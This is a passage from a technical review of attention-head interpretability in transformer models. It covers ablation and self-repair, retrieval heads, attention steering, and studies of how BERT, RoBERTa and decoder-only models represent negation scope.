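The sparsemax model at first seemed more transparent, because its heads scored higher for parts of speech and names, and nine of them now made a significant difference when removed one at a time. If the tests used the usual 5% level, about three of the 64 heads would appear significant by chance, so some of the nine may be false positives.

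Training removed 43 of the sparse model's 64 heads, nine more than in the softmax model, even though heads that each matter more should be harder to prune. The removed heads included most of those that specialised in names or parts of speech. Five of the ten surviving encoder heads were position heads, and the one with the strongest part-of-speech pattern attended almost exclusively to the word "the". Baan and colleagues questioned whether sparsity improves transparency at all.

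The two findings about the sparsemax model are compatible, since the nine heads that matter individually could all be among the 21 that survived pruning. The comparison between 43 and 34 removed heads is rough, because the researchers tuned $\lambda$ separately for each model and the number of heads removed depends on it. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that a clear pattern indicates an important head, because sparsemax made the patterns clearer and pruning then removed most of the heads that had them.

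### Three criteria for transparent attention

Baan and colleagues ended with three conditions that multi-head attention should meet to be transparent:

1. It should have as few heads as possible.
2. The heads should not overlap in what they specialise in.
3. Researchers should have the right metrics to measure interpretability.

If a model met the first two conditions, ablation would be easier to interpret because no other head could perform the removed head's function. The pruned sparsemax model comes closest to meeting the first condition but fails the second, because many of its remaining heads track relative position.

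The conditions are not sufficient. The recurrent text classifiers in the 2019 dispute had only one set of attention weights, so they met the first two conditions, yet very different weights could still give nearly the same predictions. Baan and colleagues also note that their conditions leave out the assumption that the vector at each position still represents the token there. Measurements of how BERT mixes information across positions suggest that this assumption is only partly true.

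### What an unchanged score can hide

A head may contribute to the output even if removing it changes nothing, because another head may be able to do the same work. Suppose two heads both pass the name of a city from the article to the summary, and either is enough. The summary stays correct if one of them is removed, but not if both are. Testing heads one at a time would miss this, and testing larger groups quickly requires many more tests, since 64 heads form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three.

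Removing part of a model can also change how other parts behave. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the model's score for the correct next token, ignoring anything that later components do with that output. If nothing compensates, removing the head should lower the score by that amount. Self-repair is the difference between the change they observed and the change they expected:

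$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the final score would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families and sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved when the head was removed.

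Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from rescaling rather than from any backup component. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else larger. Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components have written, and that subtract less when there is less to cancel.

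The first mechanism depends on how the researcher removes the head. Rushing and Nanda examined one head of a small Pythia model on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. Setting the head's output to zero enlarged the other contributions on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output from an unrelated text did so on 91%. Baan and colleagues' gates also set the output to zero, but Rushing and Nanda studied decoder-only models, so it is unclear how much self-repair took place in Baan and colleagues' summariser.

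Average scores can also hide the effect of removing a head. If removal improved half of the summaries and damaged the other half equally, the average would not change. This is a realistic concern because the two copies of the summariser had nearly equal averages but very different scores on individual articles. A wrong place name barely changes a ROUGE score, so ROUGE is a poor test of the location head.

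### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, removed heads in groups, and chose them for a specific function. They used a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. While the model wrote its answer, they checked each head for copying. A head copies a token when its largest attention weight falls on that token in the hidden sentence and the model is writing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies:

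$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head *h* copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if it scores above 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads did, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 randomly chosen heads lowered scores much less.

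The errors also changed as more retrieval heads were turned off. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some of the heads off, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park, and with all of them off, it recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When only some heads were off, the weaker ones that remained still recovered part of the sentence, so removing heads one at a time would probably have revealed little here too.

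Retrieval heads mattered mainly when the model needed information from its input. Wu and colleagues found that switching them off in a Mistral model made little difference when it answered questions directly, mostly from what it had learned in training. Performance fell substantially when the model reasoned step by step and had to refer back to the question.

When an intact model made something up, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, which usually serves as an attention sink. The attention weights in these heads therefore give some indication of whether an answer came from the text. They are not a reliable check, because the heads were sometimes active but focused on the wrong passage.

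*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of ablation to summarisation and question answering with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model summarised BBC articles, and a trained classifier scored the summaries for factual consistency. In the first question-answering task, the answer in the supporting document had been replaced with a different name, so the model had to read the document instead of relying on memory. The second task had no document.

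| Heads switched off | ROUGE-L | Factual consistency | Questions with an altered document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 47.6 | 60.6 | 56.6 |
| 10 retrieval heads | 20.5 | 36.6 | 42.9 | 55.8 |
| 10 random heads | 20.1 | 44.5 | 61.4 | 56.2 |
| 100 retrieval heads | 19.5 | 17.1 | 39.0 | 52.6 |
| 100 random heads | 17.1 | 28.5 | 54.7 | 47.0 |

Removing 100 of the model's retrieval heads lowered the ROUGE-L score of its summaries by only 0.4 points but made them far less consistent with the facts. Removing 100 random heads lowered ROUGE-L by 2.8 points but did less harm to factual consistency. Judged by ROUGE-L alone, the random heads would therefore seem more important. If Baan and colleagues' summariser had begun to name the wrong places when it lost its location head, their ROUGE-1 test might also have missed the errors.

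The consistency scores come from another model, and they varied widely between random choices of heads. The result is clearer on the altered documents, where removing ten retrieval heads lowered the model's score by almost 18 points and removing ten random heads did not lower it.

Gema and colleagues also used the damaged model to improve the intact one. At each step, their method lowers the probability of tokens that the damaged model favours, especially when the intact model is uncertain. This raised factual consistency from 47.6 to 66.1, and ROUGE-L was 19.5.

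*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) trained models to prefer their normal answers to the answers they gave with their retrieval heads switched off. On a benchmark of long-text tasks, this raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 46.4 to 48.7 for inputs of 128,000 tokens. Switching off random heads instead raised it to 47.0, so most of the gain depended on the choice of heads. The advantage was clearest in tasks that require finding and citing passages. On summarisation, the versions trained with other heads switched off did slightly better.

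The gains were smaller in Qwen3, where random heads worked slightly better than retrieval heads on the longest inputs. Ma and Okazaki found that the method helped most when a few heads did most of the retrieval. They compared only four models, but the pattern suggests why ablation studies disagree, since no small group of heads is essential when many share a function.

### Redirecting cross-attention in a summariser

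Cao and Wang's method, attention head masking, hides some article tokens from BART's attention heads without switching any head off. Before the softmax, they add minus infinity to the score of every article token they consider unimportant, which makes its weight zero. The head then divides its attention among the remaining tokens. BART's parameters stay the same.

The study first gave the model an unrealistic advantage by taking the important tokens from the human summary. To measure the effect of each cross-attention head, it compared the summary produced when a mask restricted the head to those tokens with the one produced when the head attended equally to the whole article. Masking heads in the top layers improved ROUGE-1 most. The gain from masking all the heads in a layer differed from the sum of the gains from masking them separately, so the heads do not select content independently.

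The best result came from masking 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer, which Cao and Wang take as evidence that partial masking works best. In practice the important tokens are unknown, so they trained a separate model to predict them and searched again for the best heads to mask. These were all 16 heads in the bottom layer for CNN/Daily Mail and 12 heads in the third layer for the other two datasets. The choice of layer and heads matters, but the results do not support a general rule that some heads should stay unmasked.

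The best layer may have moved because the predictions of important tokens contain errors. If an error stops only the bottom layer from attending to a word that BART needs to copy, later layers still can, but the same error at the top layer may cause BART to lose the word.

| Dataset | ROUGE-1 without masking | ROUGE-1 with masking |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 44.19 | 45.54 |
| New York Times | 53.00 | 53.52 |
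| XSum (BBC articles) | 45.36 | 45.35 |

Masking helped most on CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries copy a lot from the article, and not at all on XSum, where they paraphrase more. Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries, each with one written with masking and one without. They judged the summary with masking more informative in 36.0% of ratings and the one without in 19.3%. They rarely saw a difference in how accurately the summaries reflected the article.

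The gain was larger when BART was fine-tuned on one newspaper dataset and tested on another. A model fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail scored 31.11 on *New York Times* articles without masks, and 34.98 with masks from a predictor trained on 10,000 *Times* examples. Some of the improvement in these experiments comes from what the predictor learned about summaries, but the predictor influences BART only through the attention weights. Cross-attention therefore does control which parts of an article enter a summary.

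BART's summary changes when a researcher forces its attention onto certain words. But the words with the largest weights in an unaltered model may not be the ones that determined its summary, so this experiment is not enough to treat BART's ordinary heatmaps as an explanation.

### A bias towards function words in every head

Dangal and Shakya raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head to test whether these tokens relay context across a sentence. If they do, more attention to them should help a model use earlier words. The effects below are in percentage points on the researchers' measure of how prediction declines with distance.

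| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement (at most 0.33) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 2.82 better at 15 tokens, 1.53 worse at 40 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2 | Up to 5.03 worse, at 10 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya call the harm to the larger Llama model preliminary because it rests on two seeds. The result also calls for caution because the largest loss came with a bias of 0.1, the weakest they tried, which can raise an attention weight by at most about 11%. It would be surprising if such a weak bias did more damage than one twenty times as strong.

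They checked the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so they can't rule out that the attention sink absorbed the bias at 40 to 90 tokens, where they most wanted to see an improvement. They also tested only base models on English encyclopaedia text of up to 512 tokens, and did not try biasing particular layers or heads.

At the strongest setting, attention to function words rose by 16% to 24%, which is less than one would expect. That setting, a bias of 2.0, multiplies the exponential of a token's score by about 7.4. If function words held a tenth of a head's attention, it would raise their share to 45%. For the rise to be so small, they would have to hold about four fifths of the attention already, which seems unlikely in models with strong sinks. The test may therefore have changed the models' attention less, or less evenly, than the researchers intended.

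In a separate experiment, inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. But a vector at one position can influence another position only if some head attends to it, so the information and the attention cannot be separated in this way. A more cautious reading is that the models already gave these words about as much attention as was useful.

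They also argue that attention does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but one of their main comparisons is evidence against this. As distance increases from 5 to 80 tokens, average attention falls by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in the smaller Llama model. OPT-1.3B, where attention fell less, also retrieved the right name more often at 80 tokens, in 84.0% of trials compared with 58.5%. The stronger evidence for their claim is that both models retrieved better at longer distances, where attention was lower. In that test, however, the facts were also further apart, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

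### Why selected heads and uniform changes give different answers

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison, because it applies the same intervention to selected heads and to all heads. Its method, PASTA, lets a user highlight part of the input, such as an instruction to answer in a particular data format. In each chosen head, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on tokens outside the highlighted part by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Highlighted words that had 0.1 of a head's attention would then have 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92.

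They tested the change on one head at a time, using 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and kept the heads where it worked well on every task. Changing only these heads raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's share of correctly formatted outputs from 60.0% to 96.6%. Changing every head made the model perform worse than changing none. They suggest this amplified the instruction at the expense of other information the model needed, and disrupted heads with unrelated functions.

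Changing every head combines helpful and harmful effects, so a result near zero may mean that they cancelled out. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method selects heads by how much they contribute directly to the model's output. Steering only the rejected heads gave worse results, in some settings worse than leaving the model unchanged.

But changing attention in every head, rather than only in selected ones, can also change a model's behaviour as intended. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant to attention scores in all heads and layers, as Dangal and Shakya did, but applied it to the words of an instruction. Across 15 tasks, their method matched or outperformed PASTA and ordinary prompting.

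The strength of the change may explain why this worked when applying PASTA to every head did not. PASTA multiplies the other weights by 0.01, which is equivalent to adding 4.6 to the scores of the highlighted words. The table compares this with a milder bias of 2, both in a head that gives little weight to the instruction and in one that already attends to it.

| Attention to the instruction | Original share | With a bias of 2 | With a bias of 4.6 |
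|---|---|---|---|
| Head that mostly ignores it | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Head that already attends to it | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

A mild bias most affects heads that already attend to the instruction and barely changes the others, so it partly selects heads by itself. Guardieiro and colleagues give a similar reason for not choosing heads in advance. They also warn that too strong a bias suppresses other text the model needs.

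Which words receive the extra attention also matters. An instruction determines what a correct answer looks like, so a model that gives it too little attention could improve a lot by attending to it more. The word "of" rarely determines an answer, and nothing suggests that the models were giving it too little attention. Dangal and Shakya's result is therefore evidence against one particular use of extra attention, and only weak evidence about whether attention affects outputs in general.

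Researchers also differ in whether they use attention weights to select heads. Zhang and colleagues chose heads by the results of steering them, and Sun ranked heads by how much switching each one off changed the model's uncertainty. Neither method uses information about where a head normally attends, so its success does not show that a person could have found the same heads on a heatmap. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) uses the weights, choosing about a quarter of the heads in each steered layer because they already attend to the relevant parts of the prompt.

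Retrieval heads provide the best support for reading attention weights as explanations. Wu and colleagues identified these heads by where their largest weights fell, then switched them off in new tests and found the predicted loss of retrieval. Their score compares the weights with the token the model is writing at that moment, unlike the measures used to identify the location head.

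## Negation scope: a controlled fine-tuning experiment on BERT and RoBERTa

Researchers can check the words that retrieval heads copy against the text, but linguistic knowledge is harder to test. In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) studied one example of this knowledge, the scope of negation. They added a control task to separate what a model learns about negation from changes that any fine-tuning might cause.

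### Cue and scope

Negation reverses the truth value of a statement. The word that expresses it, such as "not" or "no", is the negation cue, and the words it affects are its scope. In "and you know not whether for good or ill", the cue is "not" and the scope runs from "you" to "ill". The word "and" is outside the scope because it only joins the statement to what came before. The training labels that Zhao and Bethard used include the cue in the scope, so the scope here is eight words long.

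They hypothesised that in some attention heads, words inside the scope of a negation cue attend mainly to the cue, while words outside it attend mainly to other words. In a heatmap of such a head, the column for "not" would be bright in the rows from "you" to "ill" and dark in the row for "and".

### Four steps and a premise

Zhao and Bethard proposed a method that researchers could also apply to other linguistic phenomena:

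1. State how attention might represent the phenomenon, in a form that gives each head a score without extra training.
2. Choose a task that a model can't do well without knowledge of the phenomenon.
3. Design a control task with the same kinds of input and output that a model can learn without that knowledge.
4. Fine-tune copies of the model on each task and compare how the heads' scores change.

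The method assumes that if an attention pattern explains how a model handles negation, training the model on negation should strengthen that pattern. If the pattern fades or stays the same, the model must be relying on something else. The pattern must also strengthen more than it does after training on the control task.

This premise is reasonable but not certain. A pretrained model might already have a usable pattern, and fine-tuning might only train later layers to use it. The heads' scores would then stay the same even though the model depended on those heads. A pattern could also grow stronger as a by-product of training while the model labelled words by other means. The comparison with a control task rules out neither possibility, and ruling out the second would require altering the heads.

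### A head as a classifier

To score a head, Zhao and Bethard treated it as a classifier. A word counts as in scope if its largest attention weight falls on the cue:

$$\text{prediction}(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_j a_{ij} = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word *i* to word *j*, and *c* is the position of the cue. The rule has no trainable parameters, so it avoids a common problem with probes, which can learn a task themselves instead of revealing what the model already encoded.

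Suppose that an invented head reads the example sentence, and that its largest weight falls on "not" for three words: "know", "whether" and "and". It is right about "know" and "whether" and wrong about "and". Its precision is therefore 2/3, or 0.67. It finds two of the eight in-scope words, so its recall is 2/8, or 0.25. Together these give its F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.25}{0.67 + 0.25} \approx 0.36$$

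The rule records only where the largest attention weight falls. If a head assigns 0.4 of an in-scope word's attention to the cue and 0.5 to BERT's separator token, the rule doesn't count that word, even if the head assigns almost no attention to the cue from words outside the scope. Since BERT's heads often favour the separator, the rule may miss heads that distinguish scope without giving the cue the largest weight.

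### Before fine-tuning

The base version of BERT has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Zhao and Bethard gave each one a percentage score on ConanDoyle-neg, a set of Sherlock Holmes stories in which annotators had marked cues and scopes.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word attends to the cue | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
| Every word attends to the word before it | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
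| Average head | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Best head (layer 8, head 4) | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |

The second row shows the best of several baselines that always attend a fixed number of words away. It predicts that a word is in scope only if the word comes directly after the cue. Several of BERT's heads attend to the neighbouring word, but the best head scored far higher than this baseline, so it was doing more than that.

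The baseline in the first row, which predicts that every word is in scope, is harder to beat. It reaches 50.7 because about a third of the words are in scope. Zhao and Bethard call it "somewhat unrealistic" because an attention head is not given the cue's location and must find the cue before attending to it. That objection is reasonable, but a head that attended to the cue from every word would have learned to find negation words but nothing about their scope. The baseline is therefore a fair comparison for a claim about scope, and the best head beats it by only 3.1 points.

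The head's precision is more impressive. Of the words it picked, 76% were in scope, more than twice the share among all words.

Since Zhao and Bethard chose the best of 144 heads by its score on these stories, they needed to rule out luck and simpler explanations. They fitted a regression that predicted how much attention each word gave the cue in this head, using the word's distance from the cue and whether it was in scope. Both helped predict attention, but scope explained far more of the variance (207.7 against 1.5 in an analysis of variance). However, a simple distance term may not capture attention that drops off sharply within a few words.

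They also scored the heads on the SFU Review corpus, which contains reviews of films, books and consumer products. Its annotators followed different rules, for example about which sentences contain negation. Head 4 in layer 8 again had the highest F1, which is unlikely to be luck. Across all 144 heads, the rankings from the two corpora had a Kendall's tau of 0.415, so about 71% of pairs of heads were in the same order in both. If the heads had only learned patterns specific to Victorian prose, the rankings should have agreed much less.

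### The negation task and the control task

Zhao and Bethard fine-tuned BERT to label each token of a sentence as inside or outside the scope of a negation. They trained it on 662 examples from the Holmes stories and tested it on 200. They put curly brackets around the negation cue, so the model only had to identify the cue's scope.

*NegBERT* (2019) had already shown that BERT could learn the task through fine-tuning. It reported the best results at the time on every public dataset of negation scope, and its models also worked well on text from other domains.

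The control task used the same stories and the same two labels, but assigned the labels arbitrarily. Each distinct token in the training vocabulary had one fixed label in every sentence, with the two labels in roughly the same proportions as in the real task. For instance, "good" might always be in scope and "know" always out of scope. A model can learn this task only by memorising each token's label, so Zhao and Bethard tested models only on tokens that had appeared in training.

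The experiment used ten fine-tuned models for each task, because fine-tuning the same model twice can give noticeably different results. BERT-base reached an average F1 of 92.8 on negation scope and an accuracy of 95.9% on the control task. The models trained on the control task evidently learned nothing about negation from it, since they scored only 35.4 on negation scope, about what labelling a third of the words at random would give.

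### What fine-tuning changed in BERT-base

| F1 as a negation classifier | Before | After control task | After negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head (layer 8, head 4) | 53.8 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Average of 144 heads | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

Both gains over the control were statistically significant. The best head's score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.9 after the negation task and 6.7 after the control, but the averages differed by almost 15 points. Zhao and Bethard tracked the same head throughout and did not choose a new best head after training, so the gain does not come from a second round of selection.

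The largest gains were in layers 6 to 10. Training on the control task produced smaller changes with no such concentration.

Across all 144 heads, how well a head detected scope before fine-tuning had almost no relation to how much it improved. The correlation between a head's initial F1 and its gain averaged 0.08 and was significant in only five of the ten runs. The best head was an exception, gaining about 14 points while the average head gained two. In the other three models, the correlation was weakly negative.

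Zhao and Bethard suggest that sensitivity to negation is spread across many heads, which would help to explain why models often still work when a few heads are removed.

Fine-tuning also made the heads more consistent across datasets. After training on the Holmes stories, the average tau between the rankings of heads on the stories and on the reviews rose from 0.415 to 0.516. After the control task, it was 0.409. The model never trained on the reviews, so a closer fit to the Holmes stories alone would not explain the increase.

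Even so, the best head (head 4 in layer 8) gave its largest weight to the cue for only 58.6% of in-scope words, while the fine-tuned model found 89.7% of in-scope tokens. Where the head's largest weight pointed elsewhere, the model must have used other heads, or information that had reached the word by another route. A heatmap of this head would therefore leave out much of the scope the model identified.

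### Four models, two of which beat the control

Zhao and Bethard repeated the experiment on BERT-large and on the base and large versions of RoBERTa. All four learned the negation task, with F1 scores of about 93 to 96.

| | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best head before fine-tuning, F1 | 53.8 | 31.1 | 41.0 | 32.3 |
| Average head before fine-tuning, F1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
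| Average head after control task, F1 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Average head after negation task, F1 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 13.2 |
| Consistency before fine-tuning, tau | 0.415 | 0.471 | 0.482 | 0.493 |
| Consistency after control task, tau | 0.409 | 0.487 | 0.006 | 0.561 |
| Consistency after negation task, tau | 0.516 | 0.531 | 0.530 | 0.584 |

The BERT-large results show why the experiment needed a control. The average head's score rose from 5.9 to 8.0 after training on negation, a larger relative gain than in BERT-base, but it rose to 8.3 when the model memorised arbitrary labels instead. Attention in BERT-large could therefore move towards the cue without the model learning about negation.

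In all four models, the average head scored significantly higher after the negation task than before it, but only in the two base models did it also score significantly higher than the control. Zhao and Bethard conclude that attention to the cue helps explain how the base models handle scope, and that the large models may rely on other mechanisms.

The evidence for this division between base and large models is weaker for RoBERTa than for BERT. RoBERTa-large beat its control by 1.7 points, slightly more than the 1.4 points for RoBERTa-base, but its scores varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 2.7 after the negation task, against 1.4 for RoBERTa-base). With only ten runs per task, the experiment may have missed a real effect in RoBERTa-large. The negative result is more convincing for BERT-large, where the control did slightly better than the negation task.

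The consistency scores also differ between the large models. In RoBERTa-large, the control task raised consistency almost as much as the negation task did. In BERT-large, the control task almost eliminated consistency, possibly because this was the only model that memorised the control labels perfectly. BERT-large was therefore far more consistent after the negation task than after the control task, but only slightly more consistent than before fine-tuning.

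The best heads of the other three models all beat the best fixed-distance baseline but scored below the 50.7 that a classifier gets by putting every word in scope. Of the words that RoBERTa-base's best head picked, 92.9% were in scope, but the head found only 19.1% of all the words in scope. The word right after a cue is usually in its scope, so a head that attends to the cue mainly from nearby words can be very precise without representing where the scope ends. Zhao and Bethard report their regression results only for BERT-base's best head.

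A later review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), simplifies these findings. It cites the experiment as evidence that BERT encodes negation scope and notes that heads became more sensitive in all the models, but its summary omits the control task, which two of the four models failed to beat.

### What the design could not rule out

Zhao and Bethard chose the best epoch (pass through the training data) by its results on the test examples. This probably inflates the models' scores on both tasks, but it matters less when comparing the tasks, since they chose the epoch the same way for each.

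Zhao and Bethard tested only one way attention could represent scope. As they point out, in-scope words might attend to one another in a tree that leads to the cue. In the example sentence, "ill" could attend to "good", "good" to "whether" and "whether" to "not". Information about the negation would then reach every word, but the classifier would count the head as correct only for "whether". A negative result for BERT-large is therefore stronger evidence against direct attention as the main mechanism than against attention in general. They also left the value vectors for later work, so it is unknown how much information a head that attended to "not" took from it.

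The experiment did not involve removing any heads. Attention to the cue grew while the model was learning to label scope, but nobody knows whether the model would have labelled scope any worse without head 4 in layer 8. Removing that head alone might not have answered the question, because models often compensate well for a missing head.

The control task also has a weakness. Its labels depend only on the token itself, so a model can solve it without using any other position, whereas the negation task requires the model to relate each word to a marked cue. A difference in results between the two tasks could therefore come from learning about negation or from learning to relate words to any marked word. A stricter control might put brackets around an arbitrary verb and require the model to label the words in the same clause.

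### Negation or clauses?

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on the vectors inside the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Unlike Zhao and Bethard's, their BERT models distinguished capital letters. They trained a classifier to tell from a single word's vector whether "not" appeared elsewhere in the sentence. It was right 72% to 77% of the time on 16,000 new sentences, half of which contained "not".

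Kletz and colleagues then compared words inside and outside the scope. In "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", "here" is in the scope of "not" and "must" is outside it. Words far from "not" held less information about it, so they compared words at equal distances. At nearly every distance, the classifier did slightly better with words inside the scope. This supports one part of the original hypothesis, that information about the cue collects in the words it affects.

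But when Kletz and colleagues repeated the test with words other than "not", they found the same pattern. A word's vector held more information about other words in its own clause than about words outside it. They suggest that the models may simply represent clauses, which would also capture much of negation scope because it usually follows clause boundaries.

Head 4 in layer 8 may therefore just link each word to some prominent word in its clause. Such a head could attend to "not" from most of the scope without treating negation differently from anything else. Scope would still matter more than distance in the regression, because most words in the scope share a clause with the cue. The ranking of heads could also stay similar across stories and reviews, since both contain clauses. Separating the two explanations would require sentences where the scope and the clause differ, or a test of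 whether the head attends in the same way to an ordinary adverb in place of "not".

### Attention to "not" in decoder-only models

The hypothesis needs changing for decoder-only models, where a word cannot attend to later words. In "you know not whether for good or ill", neither "you" nor "know" can attend to "not", so a head could show the pattern only for the part of the scope that follows the cue.

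Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, they could tell almost perfectly from the vector at the end of the negated phrase whether the prompt contained "not". Some early heads must therefore have carried this information from "not" to "amphibian", directly or through the word between them.

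Even so, the largest weight may not have fallen on "not". Zhou and colleagues measured attention from the last token of their prompts in six models. On average, the first token, which usually acts as an attention sink, and the last token itself together received 64% to 80% of it. Such heads would score low under Zhao and Bethard's rule, even if their smaller weights carried all the information needed.

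Zhou and colleagues also restricted attention in chosen layers, letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token. In Llama 3.1, doing this around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so attention in those layers helps the model respond to "not". Doing it around layer 17 improved accuracy. In the unaltered model, later attention heads seem to push it towards words that often occur with the negated word, which produces completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

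Restricting attention in every layer from a chosen one to the last raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The starting layer was the one that worked best on these same prompts, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Even so, a model can contain heads that handle negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. In that case, a heatmap of the helpful heads would show a computation that later heads had overridden.

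Evidence from the much smaller GPT-2 is less clear. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) switched off heads in layers 4 to 6, which made the model less sensitive to negation in sentences built from templates. On 360 sentence pairs from an outside benchmark, the same change made the model very slightly more sensitive, moving the average score from 0.762 to 0.755 (lower means more sensitive). The heads may matter only for sentences like those used to find them.

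None of these prompts required a model to mark where a scope ends. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) did test this on sentences from the SFU Review corpus, giving each model ten worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, identified the scope in 76.0% of sentences when asked to copy out the words, but in none when asked to write a 0 or 1 for each token. The older GPT-J scored 56.9% and 0%. Success at the task depends heavily on the form of the answer, so failure in one format is weak evidence that the model does not represent scope.

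Yanaka and Yamamoto next looked for a small set of heads responsible for the task. For each model, they found the heads with the strongest causal effect, averaged their outputs over many prompts and added the result to the model's internal vector when the prompt contained no examples. This made the models extract negation cues in most of the sentences they had handled correctly with examples. For scope, it worked in half of the sentences at best, and often in almost none. Knowledge of scope may be spread over more heads, as Zhao and Bethard suspected. But Yanaka and Yamamoto also note that scope answers are several tokens long, which may make the task harder to trigger in this way.

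### A large change in attention with a small effect

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured both attention weights and their effects. They compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with their negated versions ("What is not the capital of Spain?"). When models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

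They then examined cases where the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had correctly changed its answer in response to "not". They interfered with one attention path at a time and measured how much of negation's effect on the model's preference between the two answers this undid or reproduced. The direct path from "not" to the end of the prompt accounted for at most 1.3% of the effect. The path from "not" to the words that set the type of answer, such as "the capital of", accounted for up to 15.1%. Any attention to "not" in a heatmap for the last token would therefore reflect little of the word's effect on the answer. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, describes a similar route in which the negation first merges with the words that express the relation.

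The clearest change in attention was elsewhere, in layer 31, where one head gave 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain" when the question was positive and only 8.6% when it was negated. When Yoon and colleagues restored what the head normally takes from those words, they undid only 0.8% of the effect of negation, even though on a pair of heatmaps the change would look like the model using less of the information that leads to "Madrid".

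They had more success with a group of heads. They ranked heads by how much negation changed their attention weights, then restored the full outputs of the top five, which undid 21.4% of the effect. Restoring five random heads from the same layers undid only 2.1%, so the ranking did identify heads that mattered. But this intervention is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because restoring a head's full output also restores the information it draws from every other word in the prompt.

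The same head's attention to words such as "Spain" also fell when the model wrongly repeated its answer, but less sharply, from 38.1% to 17.2%. This smaller drop could explain the error, so Yoon and colleagues tested it by removing everything those words contributed to the output of five such heads. The model still repeated its original answer in 94.9% of these cases. When they instead doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 neurons of the feed-forward blocks, which attention heatmaps don't show, the figure fell to 58.6%.

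## Comparing attention before and after fine-tuning

Zhao and Bethard chose one attention pattern in advance and checked whether fine-tuning strengthened it. Other researchers have compared all of a model's attention weights before and after fine-tuning, often to find where in the network it learned the new task. This approach assumes that attention changes most in the layers that matter most for the task, but evidence from larger models suggests that this is often wrong. Changes in attention towards a particular kind of word can still closely track gains in performance.

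### BERT on seven language tasks

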